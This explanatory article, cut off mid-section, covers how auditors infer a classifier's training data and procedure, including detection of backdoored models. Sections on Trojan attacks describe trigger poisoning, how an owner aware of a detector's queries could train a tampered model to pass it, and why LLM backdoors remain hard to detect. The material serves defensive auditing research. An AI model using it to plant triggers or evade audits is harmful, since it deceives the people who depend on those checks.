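# Auditing how a classifier was trained using white-box access and continuous inputs

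## What can an auditor hope to learn about a classifier's training?

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into fixed classes, such as email into spam and legitimate mail. Its developer trains it on labelled examples, adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until its outputs agree with the labels. The finished classifier runs without those examples, and developers usually keep them private. A training audit tries to infer the data and the training procedure from the finished classifier. Many of the techniques come from privacy research, where the concern was that a published model might leak facts about the people in its training data, and auditors use the same leakage to learn how a model was trained.

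A firm might sell a spam filter but refuse to say whether people or a large language model (LLM) wrote its training emails. The firm may have had good reasons to use an LLM. Labelled data is slow and expensive to collect, whereas a developer can use an LLM to generate as many examples as they like, including more of whichever class is scarce, without handling anyone's private mail. *Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied this situation for three classification tasks, including spam detection on Enron-Spam, a public collection of spam and of ordinary mail from the energy company Enron.

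The firm's filter is the target classifier, the trained model whose history the auditor wants to infer. It is a synthetic classifier if an LLM generated any of its training data, and a real classifier if all of that data came from humans. A filter therefore counts as synthetic whether an LLM wrote one in twenty of its training emails or all of them.

### What the auditor can see and send

For each email, the filter returns one output probability per class, such as 0.97 for spam and 0.03 for legitimate mail. Many papers call these posteriors. They carry more information than the label alone, because two filters may both label a message spam while one gives it a spam probability of 0.97 and the other 0.61. An auditor often has little evidence besides such differences.

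The firm probably built its filter on a pre-trained language model. Wu and colleagues note that developers of text classifiers now usually start from such a model, for example BERT, which Google trained on a large body of general text and released in 2018. They then fine-tune the model by continuing its training on their own labelled examples, normally after adding a small output layer for the new task. BERT is public, so an auditor can start from the same model as the firm. But any two filters built on BERT share most of their training, so any trace of the firm's emails must lie in the comparatively small changes made by fine-tuning.

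Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 30,000 tokens for BERT). The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of real numbers, in a table and runs all later computation on these vectors. In the standard version of BERT, each vector has 768 numbers. A query written in ordinary words can therefore only feed the network combinations of vectors from this table, although the network could process any other vector of the same length.

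Whether an auditor can exploit this depends on access. With black-box access, the auditor sends emails through the filter's normal interface and reads the outputs, as any customer could. With white-box access, the auditor has the architecture and all the parameters, and can run the filter on any internal input, including vectors that correspond to no token. The auditor can then build a tuned query, which is a set of embedding vectors optimised so that classifiers with different histories respond to it differently. *Survey*, a review of data leakage from trained models (Jegorova, Kaul and colleagues, 2021), also describes grey-box access, which covers the cases in between, such as a user who can read a model's intermediate layers but does not have its parameters. None of these types of access includes the training data.

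### Four kinds of training fact

An auditor's narrowest question is whether one particular record was in the training set, such as an email that a customer sent to her bank. Answering it is called membership inference. A positive answer can harm someone when membership itself is revealing. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with one disease, anyone who can establish that a man's record was in the training set learns his diagnosis. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, doubts that such answers are often conclusive. Unless the training set covers a whole population, the man can plausibly claim that the matching record belongs to someone else with his age, job and postcode. If it does cover the whole population, his membership is already known. Researchers also disagree about how much access to the parameters improves membership inference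 over queries alone.

Distribution inference, also called property inference, concerns the training set as a whole. For the spam filter, an auditor might ask what share of the legitimate emails was in Spanish or came from one industry. Domingo-Ferrer cites other examples from the literature, such as whether a developer trained a classifier on noisy images and whether an image generator learned mainly from pictures of white men. He rates the privacy risk as slight, because a general property of a dataset reveals little about any one person in it. His exception is federated learning, where many devices train a model jointly, because one client's "dataset" may be the health measurements of a single phone owner. The slight risk mostly helps an auditor, who can show that a training set underrepresents some group without exposing anyone in it.

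An auditor may also hope to learn the origin of the data, meaning whether people or an LLM wrote the emails and, if an LLM, which one. It seems worth separating this question from distribution inference, even though the share of LLM-written records is also a property of the whole set. Two training sets may match in topic, language and proportion of spam and differ only in how they are written, and the answer may matter to an outsider, the company that runs the LLM. Wu and colleagues pose the question in its simplest form, as a choice between 1 (synthetic data was used in training) and 0 (it was not). An answer of 1 doesn't show how much of the data was synthetic or which LLM it came from.

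The last kind of fact is the procedure, meaning what the developer did with the data. It includes the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into parameter updates), the batch size (how many examples go into each update) and the number of epochs (passes through the data). It also includes tampering. Someone with access to the training run could plant examples that teach the filter to pass any email containing a certain phrase, and a customer would presumably care far more about that than about the batch size. But the ordinary settings can interfere with other audits. In the scenario of Wu and colleagues, the developer keeps settings such as the number of epochs secret. Longer training may also make a filter more confident, so an auditor who treats high confidence as a sign of synthetic data has to check that long training didn't cause it instead.

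### The general recipe

The same method can work for all of these. The auditor trains reference classifiers, which many papers call shadow models, on the target's task and records how each was trained. From each one she extracts features, which may be its parameters or its output probabilities on a fixed set of queries. She then trains a meta-classifier, a model that predicts a fact about a classifier's training from that classifier's features, and applies it to the target. For the spam filter, she would collect her own set of human-written emails, prompt an LLM for synthetic ones, and fine-tune perhaps fifty copies of BERT on human emails only and fifty more on mixtures with varying shares of LLM text. The reference classifiers $C_1, \dots, C_k$ have known labels $y_1, \dots, y_k$, where 1 stands for synthetic and 0 for real, and $\varphi(C)$ denotes the features of a classifier $C$. She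 fits a meta-classifier $M$ so that $M(\varphi(C_i))$ agrees with $y_i$ as often as possible, and her verdict on the firm's filter is $M(\varphi(C_{\text{target}}))$.

Each reference classifier provides only one training example for $M$, so every example requires a complete fine-tuning run. This is practical for a model the size of BERT but quickly becomes impractical for larger ones.

The verdict also depends on the target resembling the reference classifiers in everything except the fact being audited. Wu and colleagues mostly assume that the auditor's human-written data comes from a distribution similar to the developer's, and that both parties used the same LLM. An auditor of a real firm would not know for certain whether either assumption holds, but Wu and colleagues report that their audits still work well when either one fails.

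### Who wants such an audit

Wu and colleagues name three possible auditors: regulators, downstream users and the companies that provide LLMs. Users care about quality, because LLM-written text can carry stereotypes and invented facts, and a classifier trained on it may inherit them. For a spam filter, the concern is more mundane. Users need to know whether a filter trained on LLM-written spam catches the spam that people actually receive.

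An LLM provider has a commercial interest in knowing whether a model was trained on its LLM's output, because its terms of use may forbid customers to build competing products from that output. This motive applies mainly to targets other than spam filters, which hardly compete with LLMs.

To explain why audits matter to regulators, Wu and colleagues cite California's Assembly Bill 2013 as a mandate to disclose training datasets, including the use of synthetic data. They argue that audits would let third parties support compliance without forcing developers to open their internal records. Whether that argument holds depends on whom the disclosure laws cover.

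### What the disclosure laws require

California's AB 2013 requires developers to post documentation about their training data on their websites, with a first deadline of 1 January 2026. The statute, archived in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), lists twelve items. The last is whether the system "used or continuously uses synthetic data generation in its development". A developer may add what the synthetic data was for, but the item doesn't require it to state what share of the data was synthetic or name the LLM that generated it.

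These duties apply to generative AI, which the statute defines as AI that can generate "derived synthetic content", such as text or images, that resembles its training data. A filter that returns two probabilities does not generate such content. *California Legislature Passes Generative AI Training Data Transparency Bill* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Pillsbury, interprets the scope the same way. The statute mentions fine-tuning twice, as a form of training and as a way of substantially modifying a system, but both mentions concern generative systems.

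Even if a spam filter did generate text, its developer would have two ways to avoid the statute's requirements. First, the statute exempts generative systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity, and the developer might well claim that exemption. Second, it defines synthetic data generation as a process that creates artificial data from "seed data". Emails that an LLM writes from only a task description have no obvious seed data, unless the LLM's own training data counts.

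xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has asked the federal courts to stop California from enforcing its disclosure law against the company. A district judge refused a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November but had published no decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case at the hearing (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). The duty to disclose stays in effect in the meantime. xAI's arguments concern compelled speech, vagueness and trade secrets, so neither outcome is likely to bring classifiers under the law. Disclosures so far can be quite general. OpenAI's, as Popular AI describes it, groups the company's data into broad sources, including synthetic data.

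The European Union requires more detail, but only from providers of general-purpose AI models. Its AI Act obliges them to publish a summary of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). One section of the form covers synthetic data that the provider created, or had others create, to train directly on another model's outputs. Providers must say whether they used such data and in what medium, name any general-purpose models on the market that generated it, and give information about other models they used, including their own unreleased ones. They don't have to give the exact mix of sources, and using AI only to clean or enrich a dataset does not count. According to the notice, enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever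 is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

A small spam filter falls well outside this regime too. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Smaller models may exceptionally qualify if they are competent across a wide range of tasks, which a spam filter is not. A firm that fine-tunes somebody else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. These guidelines do not bind the courts, but a court seems unlikely to treat a program that only flags spam as "general-purpose".

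So the compliance argument is weak for classifiers. Both disclosure laws chiefly cover LLMs, which Wu and colleagues leave out of their study on the reasonable ground that firms mostly deploy smaller fine-tuned models for narrow tasks. The argument is stronger for the text summarisers they also audit. A summariser generates text, and AB 2013 has no size threshold, so the developer of a small one offered to the public in California plausibly has to disclose the synthetic data used to train it, though the EU's rules would probably not cover that model.

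The remaining reasons to audit the spam filter are private. A buyer could demand a warranty about the training data and want a way to check it, or an LLM company could suspect a breach of its terms. Either would have only black-box access unless the firm published the filter's parameters or agreed to hand them over.

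## How can one model learn to judge how others were trained?

A buyer with only black-box access to a spam filter can still choose what to send it, and ordinary emails may not be the most revealing inputs. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh et al., 2017) introduced tuned queries for image classifiers, where the optimised input is an image instead of a set of embedding vectors. The goal was to learn how much a company reveals when it hides a model's internals but lets outsiders query it.

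### A population of digit classifiers

Oh and colleagues worked mainly with MNIST, a public collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. An MNIST classifier returns ten probabilities, one for each digit. It takes about five minutes to train on one graphics processor (GPU), so the researchers could train thousands and record how they made each one.

Every classifier had a few convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters, then a few fully connected layers, which combine the results, and a last layer for the ten digits. The classifiers varied in 12 attributes. Eight concerned the architecture, such as the number of layers, the size of the filters, and whether the network used max pooling, which shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. Two concerned the training procedure, and these were the optimiser (one of three common algorithms)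 and the batch size (64, 128 or 256). The last two concerned the data. Each classifier learned from all 60,000 training images, one of two halves or one of four quarters, and the two attributes were which of these seven sets it used (the data split) and the size of that set.

These options allow 18,144 combinations. The researchers allowed 1,000 random seeds for each, which makes about 18 million possible classifiers. They trained 10,000 of them, which took about 40 days of GPU time. To keep the collection realistic, they discarded every classifier with less than 98% accuracy on held-out images. Among the 8,582 that remained, accuracy varied little with the attributes, so a meta-classifier could not learn much from accuracy alone. The researchers then added ensembles of classifiers that differed only in their seed, for a total of 11,282. Most experiments used 5,000 of these as reference classifiers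 and another 1,000 as targets.

### Fixed queries, one crafted query, and both ideas combined

Oh and colleagues compared three methods, which they named after the German word "kennen" ("to know"). In the simplest, kennen-o (the "o" is for output), the auditor picks 100 ordinary digit images at random and sends them in the same order to every classifier. Each classifier returns 10 numbers per image, or 1,000 in total. The meta-classifier, a small neural network, predicts all 12 attributes at once from these numbers.

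As before, let $C_1, \dots, C_k$ be the reference classifiers, and let $y_j^a$ be the true value of attribute $a$ for classifier $C_j$. The queries are $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and $M_\theta^a$ is the meta-classifier's prediction for attribute $a$, where $\theta$ stands for the meta-classifier's parameters. Training solves

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{a=1}^{12} \mathcal{L}\Big(M_\theta^a\big(C_j(x_1), \dots, C_j(x_n)\big),\; y_j^a\Big),$$

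where $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the meta-classifier gives the true value a low probability. Only $\theta$ changes during training, and the queries stay as they are.

The second method, kennen-i (for input), has no meta-classifier. The auditor optimises a single image $x$ so that the digit a classifier sees in it is itself the answer:

$$\min_{x} \; \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}\big(C_j(x),\; y_j\big), \qquad x \text{ a valid image}.$$

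To detect max pooling, the researchers adjusted an image until classifiers with pooling layers tended to label it "1" and those without tended to label it "0". This works like ordinary training, except that the image changes while the classifiers' parameters stay fixed. The auditor then sends the finished image to the target classifier and checks which digit it outputs. Each image can test only one attribute, which can have at most ten values because there are only ten digits.

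The third method, kennen-io, has the same objective as kennen-o, except that the queries are now variables too:

$$\min_{x_1, \dots, x_n} \; \min_{\theta} \; \sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{a=1}^{12} \mathcal{L}\Big(M_\theta^a\big(C_j(x_1), \dots, C_j(x_n)\big),\; y_j^a\Big).$$

Oh and colleagues started from a meta-classifier they had trained with kennen-o. They then alternated between updating the queries and updating the meta-classifier, switching every 50 epochs. Research on learning from model weights calls tuned queries like these "probes".

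The table shows how often each method predicted the attributes of unseen targets correctly, in percent, with every value of an attribute weighted equally.

| Method | Queries | Output used | Average of 12 attributes | Data split | Optimiser | Max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | none | none | 34.9 | 14.3 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| kennen-o | 100 ordinary images | top label | 39.5 | 30.7 | 36.1 | 58.8 |
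| kennen-i | 1 tuned image | top label | 52.7 | 29.3 | 45.7 | 94.8 |
| kennen-o | 100 ordinary images | probabilities | 73.4 | 90.0 | 71.8 | 94.9 |
| kennen-io | 100 tuned images | probabilities | 80.1 | 95.6 | 79.3 | 99.5 |

Ordinary images already work well when the auditor can read the probabilities. Tuning them raises the average from 73.4% to 80.1%. Both methods used the same reference classifiers, number of queries and kind of meta-classifier, so the comparison isolates the gain from optimising the inputs, except that kennen-io also trained for longer. An unlucky choice of ordinary images does not explain the gain. Oh and colleagues repeated kennen-o with 100 random sets of images, for 1, 10 and 100 queries, and kennen-io beat every one of them.

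Tuning adds about 13 percentage points of accuracy for filter size and the number of convolutional layers. It adds only about one point for dropout (a training technique that randomly switches off units), which ordinary images already reveal 94.6% of the time. For the data split, tuning reduces the error rate from 10.0% to 4.4%.

That last result is easy to overrate, because the reference classifiers had learned from exactly the same seven sets of images as the targets. The meta-classifier only had to match each target to one of seven known candidates. An auditor of a spam filter would rarely have a copy of the emails that the firm might have used. Still, the result shows that a classifier's outputs can depend detectably on which examples it learned from, even when all the candidate sets come from one collection.

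### How much the auditor needs to see

Performance depends heavily on how much of its output the target returns. With 100 ordinary images and only the top label for each, accuracy falls to 39.5%, barely better than guessing. Good digit classifiers nearly always agree on the most likely digit, so the top label does little to distinguish them. Using the least likely digit instead gives 54.4%, and a full ranking of the digits without probabilities gives 69.7%. Most of the information is therefore in how a classifier ranks the digits below the top one. A spam filter has only two classes, so a ranking adds nothing to the label, and an auditor would need the probabilities to learn more.

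Tuning seems to matter most when the classifier returns only its top label. With one tuned image per attribute, kennen-i averages 52.7%, well above what 100 ordinary images achieve with the same kind of output. It does best on filter size and pooling, which both affect how a network handles the spatial structure of an image, but it does slightly worse than the 100 ordinary images on the data split.

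Kennen-o improved with more queries only up to about 500, but it was still improving with more reference classifiers at 5,000, the largest number Oh and colleagues tried.

Training thousands of classifiers was impractical for the second experiment, which used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Oh and colleagues instead used 19 ImageNet classifiers that others had already trained, from five families of architecture. With 100 ordinary photographs as queries, kennen-o identified the right family 90.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers did not tune the queries because doing so would have taken too much computation.

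### When the target is unlike the reference classifiers

In the main experiment, targets and reference classifiers came from the same population, which a real auditor can't count on. Oh and colleagues therefore ran harder tests in which the targets had values of some attributes that no reference classifier had. They measured accuracy on the remaining attributes and expressed it as a share of the original advantage over guessing:

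$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy on unfamiliar targets} - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy on familiar targets} - \text{chance}} \times 100\%.$$

A score of 100% means the mismatch did no harm, and 0% means the audit was no better than guessing. When the reference classifiers had two or three layers of each kind and the targets had four, kennen-io kept 80.7% of its advantage over guessing. When the reference classifiers were trained only on quarters of the data and the targets on halves or the whole, it kept 86.8%. The lowest score was 70.0%, for a target trained with both an optimiser and a batch size that the reference classifiers had not used.

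Tuned queries suffered less than ordinary images from such a mismatch, even though the auditor had fitted them to a particular set of reference classifiers. In the worst case kennen-o kept only 64.2%, and it trailed kennen-io in every test. Oh and colleagues had no explanation for this and left it to future work.

### Whose gradients the auditor needs

To tune a query, the auditor must know how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss. If $\mathcal{L}_j$ is the loss for reference classifier $C_j$, summed over the attributes, the chain rule gives

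$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}_j \;=\; \sum_{j=1}^{k} \left(\frac{\partial C_j(x_i)}{\partial x_i}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_j}{\partial C_j(x_i)}.$$

The first factor in each term is the derivative of a reference classifier, and the second comes from the meta-classifier. The auditor trained all of these models and can differentiate through them. The target does not appear in the formula, so the auditor needs only its ordinary outputs, and only after the queries are finished.

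For images, black-box access is enough even for a tuned query, because an image is already an array of numbers and any array whose values stay within the permitted range is a valid image. Oh and colleagues clipped their queries to that range after every tuning step, so the results could go through the same interface as a photograph of a real digit, although they look odd to a human.

With text, the auditor still needs no gradients from the target. But an email interface does not accept embedding vectors, so the auditor needs white-box access to submit a tuned query, or at least a way to insert vectors after the target's embedding table.

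### Turning the method on tampered classifiers

The attributes in the MNIST study were mostly settings that a developer had chosen innocently. Later researchers used the same method to detect sabotage, such as training a spam filter to pass any email that contains a certain phrase. They call this a Trojan or backdoor attack, and they call the phrase its trigger. The filter behaves normally when the trigger is absent, so testing it on ordinary emails would not reveal the attack.

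Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, trained a meta-classifier to tell tampered classifiers from clean ones, and called the method Meta Neural Trojan Detection. Their main difficulty was that an auditor doesn't know the trigger. A meta-classifier that has seen only one kind of tampering may miss every other kind, so they drew a new attack at random for each tampered reference classifier. In the poisoned training examples, an input $x$ becomes

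$$x' = (1 - m) \cdot x + m \cdot \big((1 - \alpha)\, t + \alpha x\big)$$

and its label becomes whatever class the imagined attacker wants. The mask $m$ is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, $t$ is the trigger pattern, and $\alpha$ is its transparency. A small mask with $\alpha = 0$ pastes a patch onto an image, while a mask that covers everything with $\alpha$ near 1 lays a faint pattern over the whole of it. The researchers also varied the false label and the share of poisoned examples.

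Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 tampered reference classifiers for each of five tasks: handwritten digits, small colour photographs, spoken commands, electricity-meter records and film reviews. The reference classifiers used only 2% of the training data, while the targets used 50%, so the reference classifiers were often much worse. On the colour photographs, they reached 39% accuracy, compared with 61% for the clean targets. The ten queries began as random noise, and Xu and colleagues tuned them together with the meta-classifier, much as Oh and colleagues had done, but with a single label for clean or tampered.

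They scored the method by its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen tampered classifier as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%. Across nine combinations of task and attack, the average was just over 97%. Without tuning, the AUC dropped by as much as 30%.

In another experiment, Xu and colleagues gave a meta-classifier random parameters, froze it, and tuned only the queries. The average AUC over the same nine combinations was still about 96%. They built this variant because an owner who knows an auditor's queries and meta-classifier can train a tampered classifier that passes the test. The result also suggests that nearly all of the learning can take place in the queries, as it does in kennen-i.

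The method handled many cases that the reference classifiers had not covered, including large triggers with unfamiliar shapes and attacks that alter the parameters directly instead of poisoning the data. It did less well with unfamiliar architectures. In telling dogs from cats, the AUC ranged from 81% to 90% when the target's architecture was absent from the reference set, although that test used far fewer reference classifiers. Replacing the colour photographs with a similar public collection lowered the AUC for one type of attack from about 92% to 83%. For the digits, a substitute collection made almost no difference.

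Preparation took about 14 hours for the digit task, nearly all of it spent on reference classifiers, and each verdict then took under three milliseconds. The method therefore suits someone who has to check many classifiers for the same task, such as the operator of a model marketplace, better than a buyer with a single spam filter, who would need 4,096 training runs to get one answer.

### The text task

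Film reviews were the hardest case, and the closest to a spam filter. The targets labelled sentences from Rotten Tomatoes as positive or negative, and the trigger was one or two random words. Gradient-based tuning works through small adjustments, so it fails on words, because a small step from "good" along the gradient does not reach another word. Xu and colleagues therefore tuned embedding vectors instead of words and fed them directly into the target. They acknowledge that this requires white-box access to the target's embedding layer, so their general claim to need only black-box access does not hold for text. Their classifiers also used pre-trained word vectors that stayed fixed during training.

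The AUC on this task was 89%, the lowest of the nine. An older technique reached 96%, but it inspects the training data, which the auditor here does not have. The version with the frozen random meta-classifier reached 97%, so the 89% probably reflects how the researchers trained the meta-classifier more than any limit on what an auditor can learn from embedding vectors.

### Why tuning helps more with some facts than others

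At about the same time, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, arrived at nearly the same method for image classifiers. They also tuned up to ten inputs jointly with a meta-classifier, but theirs had only a single layer. To keep the inputs smooth, they added a term to the objective that penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. They also switched off random units in the reference classifiers during tuning so that the inputs would not depend too closely on any particular network.

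Their baseline also tests what tuning contributes. It uses the same kind of meta-classifier, trained on the outputs for random noise instead of tuned patterns. With ten inputs, noise gave an AUC of 59% on a set of small colour photographs, and tuned patterns gave 100%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, noise gave 54% and tuned patterns 92%. The gap was smaller on handwritten digits, at 86% and 100%. A single tuned pattern was not always enough. For one type of traffic-sign classifier, it gave 55%, no better than noise, whereas five patterns gave 96%.

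These gains are far larger than the 6.7 points in the MNIST study. This must be partly because noise is a weaker baseline than real images, but the facts being audited also differ. A developer's choice of filter size or optimiser affects a classifier's outputs on almost every image, so ordinary images already reveal much of it. A tampered classifier behaves like a clean one on almost everything except its trigger, so an auditor who sends the wrong inputs learns very little. Kolouri and colleagues suspect that each of their patterns becomes a mixture of many possible triggers, which a tampered classifier is likely to react to even without the exact trigger. If this explanation is right, the value of tuning depends on how widely a fact about training affects the outputs.

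The patterns also worked on triggers that had not appeared in any reference classifier. When the triggers also differed in size, the AUC on traffic signs was 80% to 83%. Patterns tuned on one type of architecture worked on the other type tested, though less well.

### What a government programme found

These results come from researchers who trained both the reference classifiers and the targets. TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, provided a stricter test. It began in 2020, and Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues published its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, in January 2026. The US standards institute NIST and its partners trained clean and tampered models for a long series of rounds, released some of the models for practice and kept the rest on their own servers. Competing teams submitted detectors without seeing the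 test models. The rounds began with image classifiers and moved through text, game-playing agents and malware detection to LLMs.

The programme converged on weight analysis and trigger inversion rather than the fixed set of tuned queries. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters. Trigger inversion starts from the suspect model and searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. Reese and colleagues judge trigger inversion arguably the more successful of the two, especially on larger models. It gave acceptable results in more than half of the rounds. The best team's AUC was above 90% in 15 of the 17 rounds for which scores were published.

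Trigger inversion also optimises an input, but it starts again for each target and usually differentiates through the target itself. It therefore tends to require the white-box access that a tuned image query avoids. It is also slow. Kolouri and colleagues ran a simplified version on traffic-sign classifiers, and it took about 30 minutes per classifier, compared with 20 milliseconds for their own patterns. But trigger inversion doesn't depend on thousands of reference classifiers. This became an advantage in later rounds of the programme, when the organisers deliberately released fewer practice models to imitate what a defender would have in practice. They sometimes released only one clean and one tampered model, which gave a meta-classifier almost nothing to learn from.

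Detectors easily overfitted to the practice models of a particular round, which is a risk for any audit that relies on a meta-classifier. Many tolerated changes of architecture and source data but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate and the number of epochs. This fits the MNIST study, where an unfamiliar optimiser and batch size hurt performance more than deeper networks did. Early detectors also tended to give poorly calibrated probabilities, even when their yes-or-no answers were reasonably accurate. An auditor who reports the probability that a model was tampered with needs better calibration.

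False positives persisted throughout the programme. Clean models often learn shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and detectors can flag these as planted triggers. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural Trojans. Because of them, a developer who has tampered with nothing can still fail an audit.

### Detection in 2025 and 2026

In an LLM round the programme held in April 2024, several teams achieved an AUC of 100%, yet the programme's final report describes today's LLMs as an unsolved security problem. The high scores appear to reflect how easy that round was. Each planted trigger was a fixed string of text that produced a fixed response, and it worked more than 95% of the time. When evaluators ran the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely and in the worst case fell to roughly the level of guessing. Attackers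 can also use triggers with no fixed wording, such as a topic or the context of a conversation, and there are far too many possible text inputs to search.

Researchers continue to propose new detectors. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* appeared in May 2026 and still cites Universal Litmus Patterns. The TrojAI report is recent, but the latest test rounds it names date from 2024, and it leaves out models with more than about seven billion parameters, advanced reasoning models and AI agents. The strongest evidence for detection therefore concerns small models with simple triggers. For tuned queries, that evidence also depends on the auditor being able to train many similar models for comparison.

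## Why not read the training history from the weights?

An auditor with white-box access to a spam filter could skip queries. The filter's parameters, most of which are weights (the numbers that multiply a neuron's inputs), determine every output it can produce, so any trace of training that shows in the outputs must also be in the parameters. The direct approach is to write all the parameters of each reference classifier in one long list, always in the same order, and train the meta-classifier on these lists. The auditor doesn't have to choose any inputs, or even know what they mean. *Set-based Neural Network Encoding Without Weight Tying* (2023) describes an earlier method, from 2020, that used weights flattened into a list to predict how well a network would perform.

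Wu and colleagues tried to read the training history from the weights of text classifiers, and their results were close to random guessing. The arbitrary order of a network's neurons probably wasn't the cause, although it is a real obstacle and the one that most research on reading weights has dealt with.

### One function, many vectors

Consider a network with one input $x$, two hidden neurons and one output:

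$$y = v_1 f(w_1 x + b_1) + v_2 f(w_2 x + b_2),$$

where $f$ keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Let the first neuron have $w_1 = 2$, $b_1 = 0$ and $v_1 = 1$, and the second $w_2 = -1$, $b_2 = 3$ and $v_2 = 4$. For $x = 2$ the neurons produce 4 and 1, and the output is $1 \cdot 4 + 4 \cdot 1 = 8$. Swapping the two neurons only changes the order of the sum, so the output is still 8, and the two networks agree for every other $x$ as well. But the flattened vectors $(w_1, w_2, b_1, b_2, v_1, v_2)$ are

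$$(2, -1, 0, 3, 1, 4) \quad \text{and} \quad (-1, 2, 3, 0, 4, 1),$$

which differ in every position.

The same holds for any number of neurons. In the notation of *Federated Learning with Position-Aware Neurons* (2022), a network with one hidden layer computes $y = v^\top f(Wx + b)$. If $\Pi$ is a permutation matrix, which reorders the neurons, then

$$(\Pi v)^\top f(\Pi W x + \Pi b) = v^\top \Pi^\top \Pi f(Wx + b) = v^\top f(Wx + b),$$

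because $f$ acts on each neuron separately and $\Pi^\top \Pi$ is the identity. In deeper networks each hidden layer has its own permutation, as *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) sets out. A layer of ten neurons already has about 3.6 million orderings, and the numbers for different layers multiply.

Two classifiers trained from different random starting values will most likely end up with their neurons in different orders. A meta-classifier that reads the parameters in the order given then has to find the same pattern in many arrangements. *Lessons Learned* (2022), a study of defences against property inference, identifies this as the reason such a meta-classifier struggles.

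### Early models without hidden neurons

The first meta-classifiers of this kind did not face the problem. In *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*, Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013) investigated whether a company that sells a classifier also reveals trade secrets about its training data. One of their targets was a speech recogniser built from hidden Markov models, which describe each phoneme (a basic sound of the language) as a chain of states with typical acoustic values. They turned each phoneme's model into a row containing the phoneme's name, 25 means and 25 variances. A decision tree then predicted whether the recogniser had been trained only on speakers of Indian English, and it labelled about 91% of the rows correctly. When they kept only the five phonemes that differed most between accents, precision and recall were at least 95% for both classes, and the tree shrank from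 more than 800 nodes to 21. Because every row included the phoneme's name, the tree could always compare numbers that described the same phoneme.

Ateniese and colleagues' other target was a support vector machine that told web traffic from DNS traffic, the lookups that turn website names into addresses. To test whether they could detect that its web traffic had come from Google's search engine, they trained 70 of these machines, half with only Google traffic as their web examples and half with no Google traffic. The meta-classifier correctly classified 93% of the rows from the first half and 96% of those from the second. But each row was a support vector, a training example that the machine stores because it lies near the boundary between the classes. The meta-classifier's inputs were therefore samples of the training data, which a neural network doesn't store in readable form.

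Both sets of figures are counts of rows, not whole classifiers. The training sets were also extreme, and Ateniese and colleagues concede that classifiers trained on them would probably perform too poorly to sell. The experiments showed that a meta-classifier could work, but they give little evidence of whether one would work on a spam filter trained on emails of which perhaps a fifth are synthetic.

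### Treating a layer as a set

Neural networks required a representation that ignores the order of neurons. In his master's thesis, *Inferring properties of neural networks with intelligent designs* (Ganju, 2018), Karan Ganju compared a sorted and normalised vector, a graph, and a group of sets, and found that the sets worked best. He and his co-authors published the approach as *Property Inference Attacks on Fully Connected Neural Networks using Permutation Invariant Representations* (Ganju, Wang and colleagues, 2018).

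Sorting puts the neurons of each layer into a standard order, so that all the permuted versions of a network produce the same vector. The set method uses a small network $\phi_i$ for each layer $i$ of the classifier. It applies $\phi_i$ to the parameters of every neuron in that layer and adds up the results:

$$L_i = \sum_{j} \phi_i(\text{neuron } j \text{ of layer } i), \qquad M(C) = \rho(L_1, \dots, L_n),$$

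where another network, $\rho$, turns the layer summaries into a verdict. A sum is the same in any order, so swapping neurons cannot change $L_i$. In the full method $\phi_i$ also receives features from earlier layers, because reordering one layer rearranges the weights that connect it to the next.

The gains over a plain flattened vector were large. The survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) reports that sorting always beat this baseline and that the set method reached accuracies between 85% and 100%. A later survey, *Inference Attacks* (2024), adds that the set method needs a much smaller meta-classifier, since one $\phi_i$ serves every neuron in its layer. The representation became standard, and all the white-box attacks reviewed in *Manipulating Transfer Learning for Property Inference* (2023) use it.

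However, this approach takes a lot of compute. To tell two training distributions apart, Ganju and colleagues trained 800 reference classifiers for each, or 1,600 for one yes-or-no question.

### A game, and a much lower score

Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, gave the task a precise definition. A trainer and an auditor both know a general distribution $\mathcal{D}$, such as emails labelled as spam or legitimate, and two ways of altering it, $\mathcal{G}_0$ and $\mathcal{G}_1$. Under $\mathcal{G}_0$, for example, 80% of the emails might have a negative tone, and under $\mathcal{G}_1$ only 50%. The game has four steps:

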